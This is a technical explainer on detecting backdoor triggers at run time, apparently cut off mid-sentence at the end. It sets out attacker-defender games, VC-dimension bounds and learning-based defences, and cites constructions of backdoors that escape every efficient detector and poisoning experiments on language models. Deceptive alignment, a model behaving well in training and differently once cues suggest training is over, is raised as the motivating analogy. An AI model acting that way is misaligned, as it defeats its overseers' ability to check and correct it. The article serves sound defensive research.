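# Detecting backdoor triggers at run time: defendable function classes, learnability and obfuscation

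## Backdoors, run-time detection and the learning theory needed

A backdoor in a machine learning model is a change that alters the model's output on certain rare inputs, called triggers, and leaves it the same almost everywhere else. Backdoors matter because few users train their own models. Most buy or download a model, or hire somebody to train one, and then judge it by its performance on ordinary test data, which rarely contains triggers.

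*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires an outside company to train a loan classifier. The classifier reads an applicant's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and answers yes or no. The bank tests it on applications that the company never saw, and it does well. But the company has built in a second rule that approves any application changed in a small, specific way, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount. It sells the recipe to people whom the bank would otherwise refuse. An applicant who wants 20,000 asks for 20,013.47 and is approved. If one ordinary application in a million has such digits, a test on 10,000 applications has about a 1 per cent chance of including one.

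In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) state the problem in terms of functions. The original function f and the backdoored function f* each take a string of n bits and return 0 or 1, like the bank's refusal or approval, and they disagree on the trigger x*. Both belong to one function class, for example the functions a given network architecture can compute with different weights, and each has a written description, such as the list of weights. The attacker may alter the model in any way that keeps it inside the class, whereas earlier theoretical work mostly considered attackers who corrupt the training data.

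What the defender can do depends on its access to the classifier. With black-box access, the bank can only submit applications and read the answers. With white-box access, it has the complete description of the classifier, so it can run the model as a black-box defender would, and can also follow the computation on a particular input step by step or retrain a copy. Christiano and colleagues give their defender white-box access. Even this may not reveal the backdoor, because it is hard to work out what a million weights do together, and the rule about last digits need not be stored in any one place.

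Alignment researchers, who study whether AI systems pursue what their developers intend, took up backdoor detection because they worry about a similar failure called deceptive alignment. This is the possibility that a model behaves well in training so that it can behave differently later, when cues suggest that training is over. Such a model would match a well-behaved one on nearly every training input and differ on the few inputs that contain the cues. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the Alignment Research Center's post about the 2024 paper, compares the well-behaved model to f, the deceptive model to f*, and an input with the cues to x*. The analogy is imperfect because ordinary training, rather than an attacker, would have produced the deceptive model.

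### Static and run-time detection

Static detection means judging whether a model has a backdoor, while run-time detection means judging whether a given input is a trigger. The bank would attempt static detection when the company delivers the classifier, and run-time detection each time an application arrives.

A static detector has to find signs of a trigger in the weights or among 2ⁿ possible inputs, whereas a run-time detector only has to check the input it is given. However, the defender must do some work on every input and may learn of the backdoor only when somebody uses it. That is often soon enough. For example, a bank can tolerate a backdoor in its classifier if it stops every fraudulent approval before paying out. Christiano and colleagues consider run-time detection sufficient where the attacker has a single opportunity to modify the model, because it effectively gives the defender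 another move after the attacker's.

The case for detecting backdoors at run time rests largely on proofs that static detection can fail. Most of these proofs concern efficient detectors, meaning those that run in polynomial time. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes on an input of n bits is at most a constant times some fixed power of n. At n = 100, an algorithm that takes n³ steps finishes after a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, or some 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second. Theorists treat polynomial time as the limit of what is feasible partly because of such figures. They also do so because the definition doesn't depend on which ordinary computer is used, and because a polynomial-time program that calls another polynomial-time program still runs in polynomial time. The definition is crude, since an algorithm that takes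 n⁵⁰ steps is useless in practice. Cryptographers use the same standard and call a scheme secure when no polynomial-time attacker can break it.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors escape every polynomial-time static detector. For detectors with black-box access, the result covers any classifier. A malicious trainer can add a backdoor such that nobody without the secret key can efficiently find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. This assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert. For detectors with white-box access, the result is narrower and covers two methods of training networks with one hidden layer. The trainer follows the method on the prescribed data and tampers only with its random numbers, yet no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored network from an honest one,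 even with all the weights and the training data. These proofs assume that certain problems are hard, in one case lattice problems that are also used in cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved a stronger result for a restricted class of deep networks, in which even a detector with unlimited computing power can find almost no sign of tampering in the full weights. Their backdoor is of a different kind, which produces unusually close outputs for distant inputs.

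In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) proved, without relying on cryptography, that deciding whether a ReLU network has a trigger patch is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. ReLU networks are a common type whose units pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero. A trigger patch is a fixed setting of certain input positions, such as a small square of pixels, that forces a chosen answer whatever the rest of the input contains. The theorem takes the patch values from a finite list. Even checking one proposed patch means ruling out an exception among all possible inputs, which is as hard as certifying that a network resists small disturbances, and deciding whether any patch exists also requires a search over patches. This is a worst-case result, and many particular networks may be easy to scan. The white-box result of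 2022 shows that particular planted backdoors evade every efficient detector, and neither theorem implies the other.

Goldwasser and colleagues also offered a run-time defence. Instead of trusting the network's output at x, the user adds random noise to x many times, runs the network on every noisy copy and averages the outputs. If h is the network as received, with outputs between −1 and 1, the averaged function is

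h̃(x) = E[h(x + t)],

where every coordinate of t is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. If a trigger is an isolated spot of "yes" in a region of "no", its surroundings outvote it. For any two inputs x and y, the averaged outputs differ by at most e√2/σ, or about 3.84/σ, times the distance between x and y. So if a trigger lies at distance r from the ordinary input that the attacker started from, setting σ to 8r keeps the two averaged outputs within half a unit of each other. The user can estimate the average by sampling: by a standard inequality, about 1,060 noisy copies put the estimate within 0.1 of the true average with 99 per cent probability. The method repairs the answer and does not need to decide whether the input was a trigger.

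The bound on the difference between outputs holds for any network, however malicious. But averaging blurs correct distinctions along with planted ones, so Goldwasser and colleagues need a smoothness assumption to show that h̃ stays accurate. They assume that the true function, the one the network should have learned, changes gradually, and that ordinary inputs are spread evenly over some region. If the true function changes by at most L per unit of distance and the input has d coordinates, averaging adds at most 2Lσ√d to the error. Christiano and colleagues describe the defence as one for models that satisfy a smoothness assumption, but the theorem's assumptions are about the true function and the input distribution. This is an advantage because users can't be sure that a network from an untrusted supplier is smooth.

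An attacker who knows σ can plant a backdoor whose triggers lie farther from ordinary inputs than the averaging reaches, and raising σ to counter this reduces accuracy. There is also no reason to expect that the cues in a case of deceptive alignment would be small changes to ordinary inputs.

### Learning a function from examples

A defender who cannot rely on small changes can instead try to work out the original function's answer on the suspicious input and compare it with the model's answer. This is a learning problem, and learning theory provides the terms for stating when it can be solved.

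An example oracle, written Ex(f, D), supplies the data. Here D is the input distribution, which gives the probabilities with which ordinary inputs occur. For the bank, D describes the honest applications. Each call to the oracle draws a random x from D and returns the pair (x, f(x)). The caller cannot choose x. A white-box defender can already compute the label f(x), so for that defender the oracle only adds a supply of typical inputs.

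Leslie Valiant introduced the standard definition of learning from such examples in 1984, under the name of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The learner knows the function class but not which function f in it labels the examples, and it knows nothing about D. It receives two numbers, an error limit η and a failure limit γ, and must output a hypothesis h such that, with probability at least 1 − γ,

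P(h(x) ≠ f(x)) ≤ η for x drawn from D.

"Approximately" refers to η, and "probably" to γ, which allows for an unlucky batch of examples. The guarantee must hold for every f in the class, every D and every η. A class is efficiently PAC learnable if some learner achieves this in time polynomial in n, 1/η and 1/γ, with a hypothesis that also runs in polynomial time. The hypothesis need not belong to the class. Christiano and colleagues use a separate quantity, ε, to limit the attacker, whose backdoored function may differ from the original on at most a fraction ε of ordinary inputs.

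Suppose the bank uses one criterion and approves everyone whose income is at least some cutoff a. The class then consists of all threshold functions on a line, one for each a. *Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) Theory* (Zhang, 2019) uses this class, which is infinite but easy to learn, to show that the size of a class is the wrong measure of its difficulty. A simple learner sets its cutoff at the lowest income among the approved examples, so it errs only on incomes between the true cutoff and its own. That gap holds more than a fraction η of applicants only if all m random examples missed a stretch just above the true cutoff that holds at least a fraction η, which happens with probability at most (1 − η)ᵐ. If η is 1 per cent and the allowed probability of failure, γ, is 5 per cent, 300 examples are enough.

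The right measure is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A function class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling them with 0s and 1s, some function in the class produces exactly those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For thresholds it is 1. A single income can receive either label, since the cutoff can lie above or below it. For incomes of 30,000 and 50,000, a cutoff of 60,000 refuses both, one of 40,000 approves only the higher, and one of 20,000 approves both. No cutoff can approve the lower of two incomes and refuse the higher, so the class shatters no set of two.

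The missing labelling shows why the measure matters for backdoors. An attacker who is limited to thresholds and wants to approve one applicant with an income of 30,000 has to lower the cutoff, which also approves everyone with an income between 30,000 and the old cutoff. The class of all functions on n bits is the opposite extreme. It shatters the whole set of 2ⁿ inputs, so an attacker can change one answer without changing any other.

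The number of examples a learner needs grows in proportion to the VC dimension. The Alignment Research Center notes that a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters, so a network with a billion parameters would have a VC dimension of roughly a billion. The Center also concedes that the resulting guarantees are notoriously weak, and real networks often learn from far fewer examples than the theory requires.

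VC dimension governs how many examples a learner needs, but not how much computing time. Suppose every function in a class has a description of 1,000 bits, so that the class contains at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ functions. A learner that returns any function consistent with its examples needs at most (1/η)(ln 2¹⁰⁰⁰ + ln(1/γ)) examples, or about 70,000 for the same η and γ as before. However, finding a consistent function by trying the descriptions one after another could take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps. Thresholds have a shortcut, but cryptography gives good reason to believe that some richer classes have none. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider their question separately for a defender with unlimited computing time and for one who must finish in polynomial time.

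## The game between attacker and defender

Christiano and colleagues define run-time detection as a game between an attacker and a defender. A function class is defendable if the defender has a method of judging inputs that lets it win nearly every time against any attacker.

The game starts with a function class F and a number ε that limits how much the attacker may change. The defender commits to a detection strategy, an algorithm that may use random numbers. Some moves are random, and we can imagine a referee making them. A round then goes as follows.

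1. The attacker, who knows the detection strategy, chooses the input distribution D and the original function f from F.
2. The referee draws the trigger x* at random from D and shows it to the attacker.
3. The attacker chooses the backdoored function f* from F.
4. The referee tosses a fair coin. On heads, the defender receives f and a fresh random input x from D. On tails, it receives f* and x*.
5. The defender accepts the pair as honest or rejects it as backdoored.

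Let (f′, x′) be whichever pair the defender receives. The detection strategy takes as input the description of f′, the input x′, the output f′(x′), the limit ε and the permitted failure rate δ. It can also call the example oracle for f′, but it has no access to the function in the other pair.

The defender wins by accepting on heads and by rejecting on tails. It also wins on tails, whatever it answered, if the attacker's f* broke the rules. Christiano and colleagues call f* ε-valid if

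P(f*(x) ≠ f(x)) ≤ ε for x drawn from D, and f*(x*) ≠ f(x*).

In the bank's case, with ε at one in a million, the altered classifier may treat at most one honest application in a million differently, and the application the referee drew must be among them. Sometimes no function in the class meets both conditions, so the attacker has no valid move. For example, if the drawn application accounts for two millionths of all applications, changing the answer to it exceeds the limit.

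### Confidence and the order of choices

A class F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some detection strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. The baseline confidence is one half, because a strategy that accepts everything wins whenever the coin comes up heads. Cryptographers use the same baseline to measure how well two distributions can be told apart. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) describes a test in which a sender tosses a coin to choose one of two distributions and draws a sample from it, and a distinguisher guesses which distribution was used. The distinguisher is judged by how far its success rate exceeds one half. In the backdoor game, the attacker influences both distributions.

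If a strategy rejects honest pairs at rate a and accepts valid backdoored pairs at rate b, it wins with probability 1 − (a + b)/2. A confidence of 99 per cent therefore means the two error rates add up to at most 2 per cent. Half the inputs in the game are triggers, but hardly any are in real use, so even these low error rates can produce many false alarms. Suppose that one application in a million is a trigger and that both error rates are 1 per cent. The bank then flags about 10,000 honest applications for every trigger it catches. If handling that many false alarms is too expensive, the bank needs a much smaller δ.

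In the game, the defender never sees a backdoored function with an ordinary input, although a bank using a backdoored classifier would see this combination almost all the time. The guarantee still limits false alarms in this case. It holds for every original function in F, and the backdoored function f* is also in F, so the attacker could have chosen f* as the original. A strategy with confidence 1 − δ therefore raises false alarms on at most a fraction 2δ of ordinary inputs to f*.

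The order of the choices is part of the definition. Spelled out, it requires that there is a detection strategy such that, for every distribution D and every f in F, the strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ, on average over triggers x* drawn from D and with the worst possible f* for each trigger. In symbols, for every D and f,

E[min P(the strategy wins)] ≥ 1 − δ,

where the average runs over x* and the minimum over all f* in F.

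The defender's strategy is fixed first, so a single strategy has to work for every D and f, although it can adapt to what it learns from the oracle. The attacker may know the strategy's code but not the random numbers it will use. Because performance is averaged over x*, a strategy may fail every time on particular triggers, as long as D rarely produces them. Christiano and colleagues point out that, in the minimum over f*, "the attacker" is only shorthand for "in all cases". The worst f* counts even if no feasible method could find it. The attacker therefore has unlimited computing power, even in the version of the game that limits the defender to polynomial time.

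### Why the trigger is random

The referee draws the trigger after the attacker chooses f and before the attacker chooses f*. The game would not work if the draw came before the choice of f or after the choice of f*.

Suppose the attacker had to choose f* before the referee draws the trigger. If f* differs from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs, the trigger would be one of those inputs with probability at most ε. Otherwise, f and f* would agree on the trigger, and the defender would win tails by default. A strategy that accepts everything would therefore win with probability at least 1 − ε/2, so every class would be trivially defendable.

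The Alignment Research Center explains that if the attacker could choose the trigger, the defender could in general do no better than chance, because the attacker would find two functions that agree on most inputs and use an input on which they disagree. The defender could not tell which function was the original, since each differs from the other on the same few inputs.

Having the referee draw the trigger x* doesn't help the defender if the attacker sees it before choosing f. The attacker can then choose an f that is unusual at x* and an f* that is normal there. Christiano and colleagues describe this as removing an existing backdoor instead of inserting a new one, and they illustrate it with indicator functions. An indicator function returns 1 at a single input, its special point, and 0 everywhere else. Let F contain all 2ⁿ indicator functions on n bits, and let D be uniform, so every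 input has probability 2⁻ⁿ.

Under the altered rules, the referee draws x* and the attacker then picks both functions. The attacker chooses f to have its special point at x* and f* to have its special point at a second random input, z. (If z happens to equal x*, the attacker gives f a different special point, chosen at random.) The two functions disagree only on x* and z, so f* is ε-valid whenever ε is at least 2/2ⁿ. On heads, the defender receives f, whose special point is random, and an unrelated random input. On tails, it receives f*, whose special point z is random, and x*, which is also an unrelated random input. The two cases have exactly the same distribution, so no strategy can win more than half the time, even with unlimited computing power. In terms of locks, the tampered lock no longer opens for the drawn code, but almost any untouched lock also stays shut for a random code.

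Christiano and colleagues regard this as an extreme failure because the class is so simple. Its VC dimension is only 1, since no function in it returns 1 on two inputs. Threshold functions also have VC dimension 1, but they would be defendable even if the attacker chose the trigger freely. A valid f* can move an income cutoff past at most a fraction ε of applicants, so the defender can reject any applicant whose income is close enough to the cutoff that only about a fraction ε of applicants lie in between. This catches every trigger and wrongly rejects at most about a fraction 2ε of honest applicants. Under the altered rules, only one of two classes that are equally easy to learn from examples would be defendable, so VC dimension would be little help in predicting which classes are defendable.

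Under the real rules, the attacker must commit to f, with its special point s, before the draw. If D is uniform, the defender can simply reject when the output is 1 and accept when it is 0.

If the coin lands heads, the defender receives f and a random input. The output is 1 only if this input is s, so the strategy raises a false alarm with probability 2⁻ⁿ.

On tails, x* is almost always different from s, in which case f(x*) = 0 and a valid f* must return 1 at x*. The only function in the class that does so is the one whose special point is x*. If the attacker picks it, the output is 1 and the strategy rejects. Any other choice of f* is invalid, so the defender wins anyway.

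The remaining case is that the referee draws f's own special point as the trigger. Then f(x*) = 1, so a valid f* must return 0 there. Every other function in the class does, and each disagrees with f on only two inputs, so the attacker can use any of them as f*, just as it could under the altered rules. The output is then 0, so the strategy accepts and the defender loses. The attacker cannot force this case, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ.

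Both error rates are 2⁻ⁿ, so the strategy wins with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. With 20-bit inputs it loses about one round in a million. No strategy can guarantee a higher probability against an attacker who may change two inputs, because the attacker can limit every strategy to 1 − 2⁻ⁿ by picking s at random and also picking f* at random whenever it has a choice. If ε is below 2/2ⁿ, the attacker has no valid f*, and a defender who accepts everything wins every round.

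The random draw of x* breaks the symmetry between the two functions. The attacker chooses f before x* is drawn, so f behaves at x* as it does at a typical input. The attacker then builds f* around x*, which makes f* unusual at the input where the defender has to judge it. The Alignment Research Center calls this rule a simple proxy for an asymmetry that is hard to formalise, and real triggers may or may not arise this way.

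### What the modelling choices give away

Yes/no outputs suit a bank's decision better than a chatbot's reply. The Center proposes treating a longer output as a series of bits, read one at a time, and ignoring unimportant ones, such as differences in phrasing. It doesn't think restricting outputs to yes or no makes a fundamental difference, and the restriction lets it use concepts such as VC dimension. But a defender who detects a trigger also learns the correct answer only when there are two possible answers, since f(x*) must then be the opposite of f*(x*). With many possible answers, it would know only that something was wrong. A defender checking a 1,000-bit reply could also raise a false alarm at any bit, so it may need each check to be 1,000 times more reliable to keep the overall false alarm rate down.

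Christiano and colleagues also show how to extend the definition to functions that return real numbers, such as a credit score. A backdoored function is then ε-valid if

E[(f*(x) − f(x))²] ≤ ε for x drawn from D, and |f*(x*) − f(x*)| ≥ 1.

For functions that return only 0 and 1, the average squared difference equals the probability of disagreement, so the condition matches the original definition. For other functions, the attacker can change more outputs. With ε at 0.01, it may shift every output by 0.1, whereas an attacker in the yes/no game must leave at least 99 per cent of answers unchanged. Changes of 1 or more still affect at most a fraction ε of inputs. The condition depends on the units, so a bank that scores applicants from 0 to 1,000 would first have to rescale the scores to make a difference of 1 large enough to matter. Christiano and colleagues offer this extension as a remark,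 and their theorems concern yes/no functions.

The attacker's control over f and D is a worst-case assumption. In deceptive alignment no adversary picks the well-behaved model, but the Center notes that it may not be possible to assume much about that model. Under this assumption, the defender cannot use what it knows about which functions and inputs are common. In the indicator class, for example, if the attacker puts half of all probability on f's special point, the strategy of rejecting every 1 turns away half of the honest inputs. The defender can repair this strategy by using the example oracle to estimate how often the output 1 occurs, and rejecting only if it occurs on no more than about a fraction ε of inputs. This is safe because an attacker who changes the answer on a more common input exceeds the limit. The repaired strategy wins with probability about 1 − ε or better for any D,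 which is good but well short of 1 − 2⁻ⁿ when n is large. Christiano and colleagues also define a milder notion, defendability on average, in which f is drawn at random from a fixed distribution over the class and the defender has to win only on average over that draw.

Other papers give the attacker different powers. In Głuch and colleagues' definition, the attacker doesn't choose the input distribution but does choose the inputs on which it tests the defender. They conclude that neither definition is simply stronger, because the game lets the attacker pick D, which makes defence harder, but uses a random trigger, which makes it easier. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) also lets the attacker choose the input x* but not the distribution. Its defender works for certain tasks by relying on an assumption about the true labels, for instance that they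 are close to a linear function of the input. The defender queries the suspect model at random points, each distributed like an ordinary input, and works out the answer at x* from the replies. Corrupting the model at and around x* gains the attacker little, since the queries rarely land there. The method needs only black-box access and tolerates noisy labels. Its guarantee is weaker than the defender's goal in the game, where winning amounts to knowing f(x*) exactly. The answer only has to be accurate on average and essentially the same as if the model had no backdoor.

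The game also tests the defender on only one trigger. The function f* may differ from f on other inputs, as long as the two differ on at most a fraction ε of inputs in total, but the defender never sees those other inputs. The game therefore doesn't model an attacker who keeps trying different triggers. If a defender misses 1 per cent of triggers, independently each time, the probability that at least one gets through is about one half after 69 attempts. But a bank that caught even one of those attempts would stop trusting the classifier, and the game doesn't count this in the defender's favour. The defender also can't compare successive inputs, which might reveal a pattern that a single input does not.

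Letting the attacker choose f* freely is another large concession, since an attacker who can only add wrongly labelled examples to the training data does not have that freedom. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if training on the altered labels reliably teaches a model to recognise triggers, then the training procedure is itself an efficient learner of the trigger rule. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and recover the rule. An attacker therefore cannot use altered labels to plant a rule that is too hard to learn.

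Kaneko also tried this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One rule depended on whether the number at a single secret position in a sequence of 16 was in the upper half of its range. Attackers installed it with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and defenders recovered it with 85 to 93 per cent. Another rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, and both sides stayed at 50 per cent, the same as guessing. The result doesn't carry over directly to the game, because Kaneko's defender already has a representative collection of labelled triggers, while Christiano and colleagues' defender has none and has to judge the first trigger it meets.

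White-box access favours the defender, but the defender has no examples labelled by the original function, since the oracle takes its labels from f′, and no earlier version of the model for comparison. A real bank would often have repayment records to check against. The attacker also chooses how to write the function down. Formally, a class is a set of bit strings together with a rule that turns each string into a function, and several strings may give the same function. For instance, reordering the hidden units of a neural network changes its list of weights but not its outputs. The attacker can therefore look for a description of f* that reveals as little as possible about the change. This can make detection much harder for a defender with limited time, but not for one with unlimited time, who can run the function on all 2ⁿ inputs and work from the complete table of answers.

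## Defence with unlimited computing time

Christiano and colleagues proved that, when the defender has unlimited computing time, the VC dimension of the class determines, up to a constant factor, how well the defender can do. No real defender has unlimited time, but the Alignment Research Center thinks the case is worth studying because a method that takes too long to run may have a fast approximation that works well in practice. For example, engineers train networks by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in many small steps, instead of using an optimal learner, which would take far too long.

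The result is Theorem 4.1 of the 2024 paper. For a function class with VC dimension d, the highest confidence with which the class is ε-defendable is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)) as d → ∞.

Θ(dε) means a quantity between two fixed multiples of dε. The defender's failure rate therefore grows in proportion to the richness of the class, d, and the share of inputs that the attacker may change, ε, until it reaches one half, which any defender can achieve by guessing. The proof shows that no strategy can guarantee a win rate above max(1/2, 1 − (d − 1)ε/2), and that some strategy guarantees at least max(1/2, 1 − 15dε).

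Suppose that d is 1,000. If ε is one in a million, the best strategy wins between 98.5 and 99.95 per cent of rounds. If ε is 1/999 or more, no strategy beats guessing. The guaranteed win rate of 1 − 15dε is better than guessing only if ε is below 1/30,000, so the theorem does not determine whether the defender can beat guessing when ε is between 1/30,000 and 1/999.

Christiano and colleagues also state that, for a sequence of classes on longer and longer inputs, the defender's confidence tends to 1 exactly when ε shrinks faster than 1/d. This version requires d to grow without limit. For example, a class with two functions, one that always returns 0 and one that always returns 1, has VC dimension 1, but the functions disagree on every input. The attacker therefore has no valid move for any ε below 1, and the defender wins every round by accepting everything, even if ε does not shrink.

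### The limit on every defender

To cap the defender's win rate, the attacker needs inputs on which it can change one answer without changing the others, and a shattered set provides them. Let S be a set of d inputs that the class shatters, and let s be one of them. The attacker chooses an input distribution D that gives each of the other d − 1 inputs probability ε and gives s the rest. If ε is too large for this, each of the d − 1 inputs gets probability 1/(d − 1) and s gets none.

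Because the class shatters S, it contains a function for every labelling of S. The attacker fixes one description for each labelling, then picks f at random from the 2ᵈ⁻¹ functions that return 0 at s. This is the same as tossing a coin for f's value at each rare input.

When the referee draws a rare input as the trigger x*, the attacker chooses the function f* that agrees with f on all of S except x*. The two functions disagree with probability at most ε, so f* is valid. When the referee draws s, the attacker leaves f unchanged, so the defender automatically wins if the coin lands tails.

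A defender who receives s can safely accept, but one who receives a rare input can't tell heads from tails. On heads, the function's values at the rare inputs are independent fair coin tosses. On tails, the attacker has reversed one of these values, which leaves them independent and fair. The pairs (f, x) and (f*, x*) therefore have the same distribution. The example oracle doesn't help, because it labels examples with the function the defender already has. The defender wins half the rounds with rare inputs and can win all the others. Rare inputs come up with probability (d − 1)ε, so its win rate is at most 1 − (d − 1)ε/2.

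The rules require the attacker to choose a fixed f, but this attacker chooses f at random. For every defender strategy, the average win rate over all 2ᵈ⁻¹ choices of f is at least the win rate against the worst one, so some fixed f serves the attacker at least as well as the random choice.

With d at 1,000 and ε at one in a million, 999 inputs each have a probability of one in a million. The defender meets one of them in about one round in 1,000 and loses half of those rounds, so its win rate is at most 99.95 per cent. In the bank's case, the classifier's original answers to 999 unusual kinds of application would follow no pattern. Nobody could tell from the classifier that an attacker had changed one of these answers, because both possible answers were equally likely.

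### Predicting an answer from examples

In the proof, the defender predicts f(x′), the original function's value on the given input, and rejects if the prediction differs from f′(x′). The defender may not have access to f, but f* agrees with f on all but a fraction ε of ordinary inputs. Examples from the oracle therefore nearly always carry the label f would have given, and the defender can try to learn f(x′) from them.

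For this, Christiano and colleagues use a method devised by David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth, which predicts the label of one new input from m − 1 labelled examples. If the examples and the new input all come from D, and the labels from some f in the class, the prediction is wrong with probability at most d/m. Rubinstein, Bartlett and Rubinstein set out the method in *Shifting, One-Inclusion Mistake Bounds and Tight Multiclass Expected Risk Bounds* as an algorithm with these steps.

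1. Put the m − 1 example inputs and the new input together, and list every labelling that functions in the class give to these m inputs.
2. Link any two labellings that differ on exactly one input. The result is called the one-inclusion graph.
3. Give every link a direction, chosen so that the largest number of links leading away from any one labelling is as small as possible. This step uses the inputs but not their labels.
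4. Now use the known labels. At most two labellings fit them. If there is one, read the prediction off it. If there are two, a link joins them, and the prediction comes from the labelling to which the link points.

In these graphs, a collection of labellings with VC dimension d has at most d times as many links as labellings, and so does every part of the collection. One can therefore direct the links so that at most d of them lead away from any labelling. Suppose each of the m inputs in turn is the new one. The method errs only if the link for that input leads away from the true labelling, which happens in at most d of the m cases. Since all the inputs come from the same distribution, the actual new input is equally likely to be any of the m, so the method errs with probability at most d/m.

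For the indicator functions of the previous section, the graph is a star. With m distinct inputs, the labelling with only 0s is in the middle, linked to the m labellings with a single 1. If every link points to the middle, at most one link leads away from any labelling, and the prediction is 0 for any input that isn't among the examples. A defender who relies on this prediction rejects whenever the output is 1, unless the examples include that input with the label 1. This is almost the same rule that won the indicator game, including the exception that handles a common special point.

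*The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is Near-Optimal for the Prediction Model of Learning* (2001) proved that no method can improve on the error bound of d/m by more than a factor that tends to 1. The usual guarantee for a simpler learner, which returns any function in the class that fits the examples, is worse by a factor of about ln(m/d). Christiano and colleagues chose the graph method to avoid this factor, which is about 5 for a VC dimension d of 1,000 and m = 200,000 examples.

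The guarantee holds only on average over samples. *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal* (Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2022) shows that, for almost any class of practical interest, the links can be directed so that they meet the requirement but concentrate the errors in a few samples, from which the method predicts very badly. This does not affect the backdoor defence, which needs only the average guarantee and draws a fresh sample for each prediction.

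The method is too slow to use in practice. The defender has to list every labelling, and a rich class can have more than 10²⁷⁰⁰ of them when d = 1,000 and m = 200,001.

### Relearning and voting

Learning from more examples labelled by f* reduces the defender's prediction error d/m, but each example has a probability of up to ε of landing where f and f* disagree, and one wrong label may spoil the prediction. With enough examples, the defender would learn f* perfectly, including its behaviour on the trigger, and would therefore predict f*(x*) and accept x*.

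Suppose the defender makes a single prediction. It fails with probability at most d/m on heads and at most d/m + (m − 1)ε on tails. In the running example, the best m is about 44,700, which guarantees a win rate of about 95.5 per cent. With the best m, the failure rate is about √(2dε), which is much larger than dε when dε is small.

Voting removes most of this loss. The defender draws r independent samples of m − 1 examples, predicts f(x′) from each, and rejects if more than half of the predictions differ from f′(x′). Wrong labels do no harm as long as they affect a clear minority of the samples, so the defender can let m grow to a fixed fraction of 1/ε. Christiano and colleagues set m to 1/(5ε), rounded up, so that a sample contains a wrong label with probability at most (m − 1)ε ≤ 1/5. They adapted the argument from a theorem by Hanneke and colleagues about poisoned training data.

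If the coin lands heads, the defender has f and every label is correct. On average, at most a fraction d/m of the votes are wrong. Markov's inequality states that a nonnegative quantity exceeds t with probability at most its average divided by t. Taking t = 1/2, more than half of the votes are wrong with probability at most 2d/m.

If the coin lands tails, the defender has f* and wants f(x*). A vote can be wrong because f and f* disagree on one of its examples, or because the method would have predicted wrongly even if every label had come from f. So if at least half of the votes are wrong, then either at least a quarter of all votes used a wrong label, or at least a quarter would have been wrong even with correct labels.

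Wrong labels strike the samples independently, each with probability at most 1/5. The chance that they reach a quarter of r samples shrinks quickly as r grows. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent trials strays from its expected value, puts it at no more than

exp(−2(1/4 − 1/5)²r) = exp(−r/200).

The failures that occur even with correct labels are not independent, because all r votes concern the same x*. Some inputs, such as the rare ones in the attacker's construction, are hard to predict from any sample, so more votes don't help. That leaves Markov's inequality, which gives a probability of at most 4d/m. This step also depends on the random trigger, because the bound d/m holds for an input drawn from D. It applies to x* because the referee draws x* from D after the attacker has fixed f. The attacker's choice of f* doesn't affect this part, because the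 labels are those of f.

Since heads and tails are equally likely, the defender wins with probability at least

½(1 − 2d/m) + ½(1 − 4d/m − exp(−r/200)) = 1 − 3d/m − ½exp(−r/200).

Because m is greater than 1/(5ε), 3d/m is less than 15dε. With enough votes, the win rate is therefore at least 1 − 15dε.

In the running example, m is 200,001, so each vote uses 200,000 examples and has at most a 20 per cent chance of including a wrong label. The term 3d/m is 1.5 per cent. With 2,000 votes, the last term is about 0.002 per cent, so the defender wins at least 98.5 per cent of rounds. The defender uses 400 million examples to judge one input. The constant 15 comes from the convenient choice of 1/5 and 1/4. Better choices in the same proof bring it below 12, still far from the 1/2 in the attacker's half.

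The defender uses only the answer of f′ on the suspicious input and a supply of typical inputs with their labels. The attacker's construction works even against a defender who reads the whole description of f′. So with unlimited time, reading the description can improve the worst-case failure rate by at most a constant factor.

The guarantee is weak for large networks. With a VC dimension of a billion, it gives the defender a 99 per cent win rate only if the attacker can change no more than one ordinary input in 1.5 trillion. But the defence relies on learning, so, as the Center points out, it will do better than its guarantee wherever learning does better than the theory. In the proof, d/m is only an upper bound on the learner's error. If a learner errs at rate η given m − 1 correct examples, the defender's failure rate is at most 3η plus the small term for the number of votes.

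The strategy uses distillation, which trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one, and ensembling, which combines the answers of several models. The Alignment Research Center regards the combination as a form of regularisation, which means steering a learner towards more ordinary functions. If ε is small compared with 1/d, the attacker has to choose a function whose other answers would lead a learner to expect the opposite answer at the trigger. Relearning produces a similar function without this oddity, and the defender checks whether the two agree. A function without a backdoor can also give odd answers. For example, a classifier that rightly makes an exception for a very rare kind of applicant will trigger a false alarm when such an applicant appears. The term 2d/m allows for these false alarms.

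### Drawing a nearby function at random

Christiano and colleagues show in an appendix that another form of regularisation works almost as well. The defender draws a function h from the class, strongly favouring functions close to f′. It accepts if h(x′) = f′(x′) and rejects otherwise. The defender does not trust f′ at any particular input, but it knows that f′ is close to f overall, so it compares f′ with a random nearby function.

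The distance between two functions g and h, written |g − h|, is the probability that they disagree on an input drawn from D. The defender also needs a prior P, which is a probability distribution over the class that it fixes without regard to f′. It then draws h with probability

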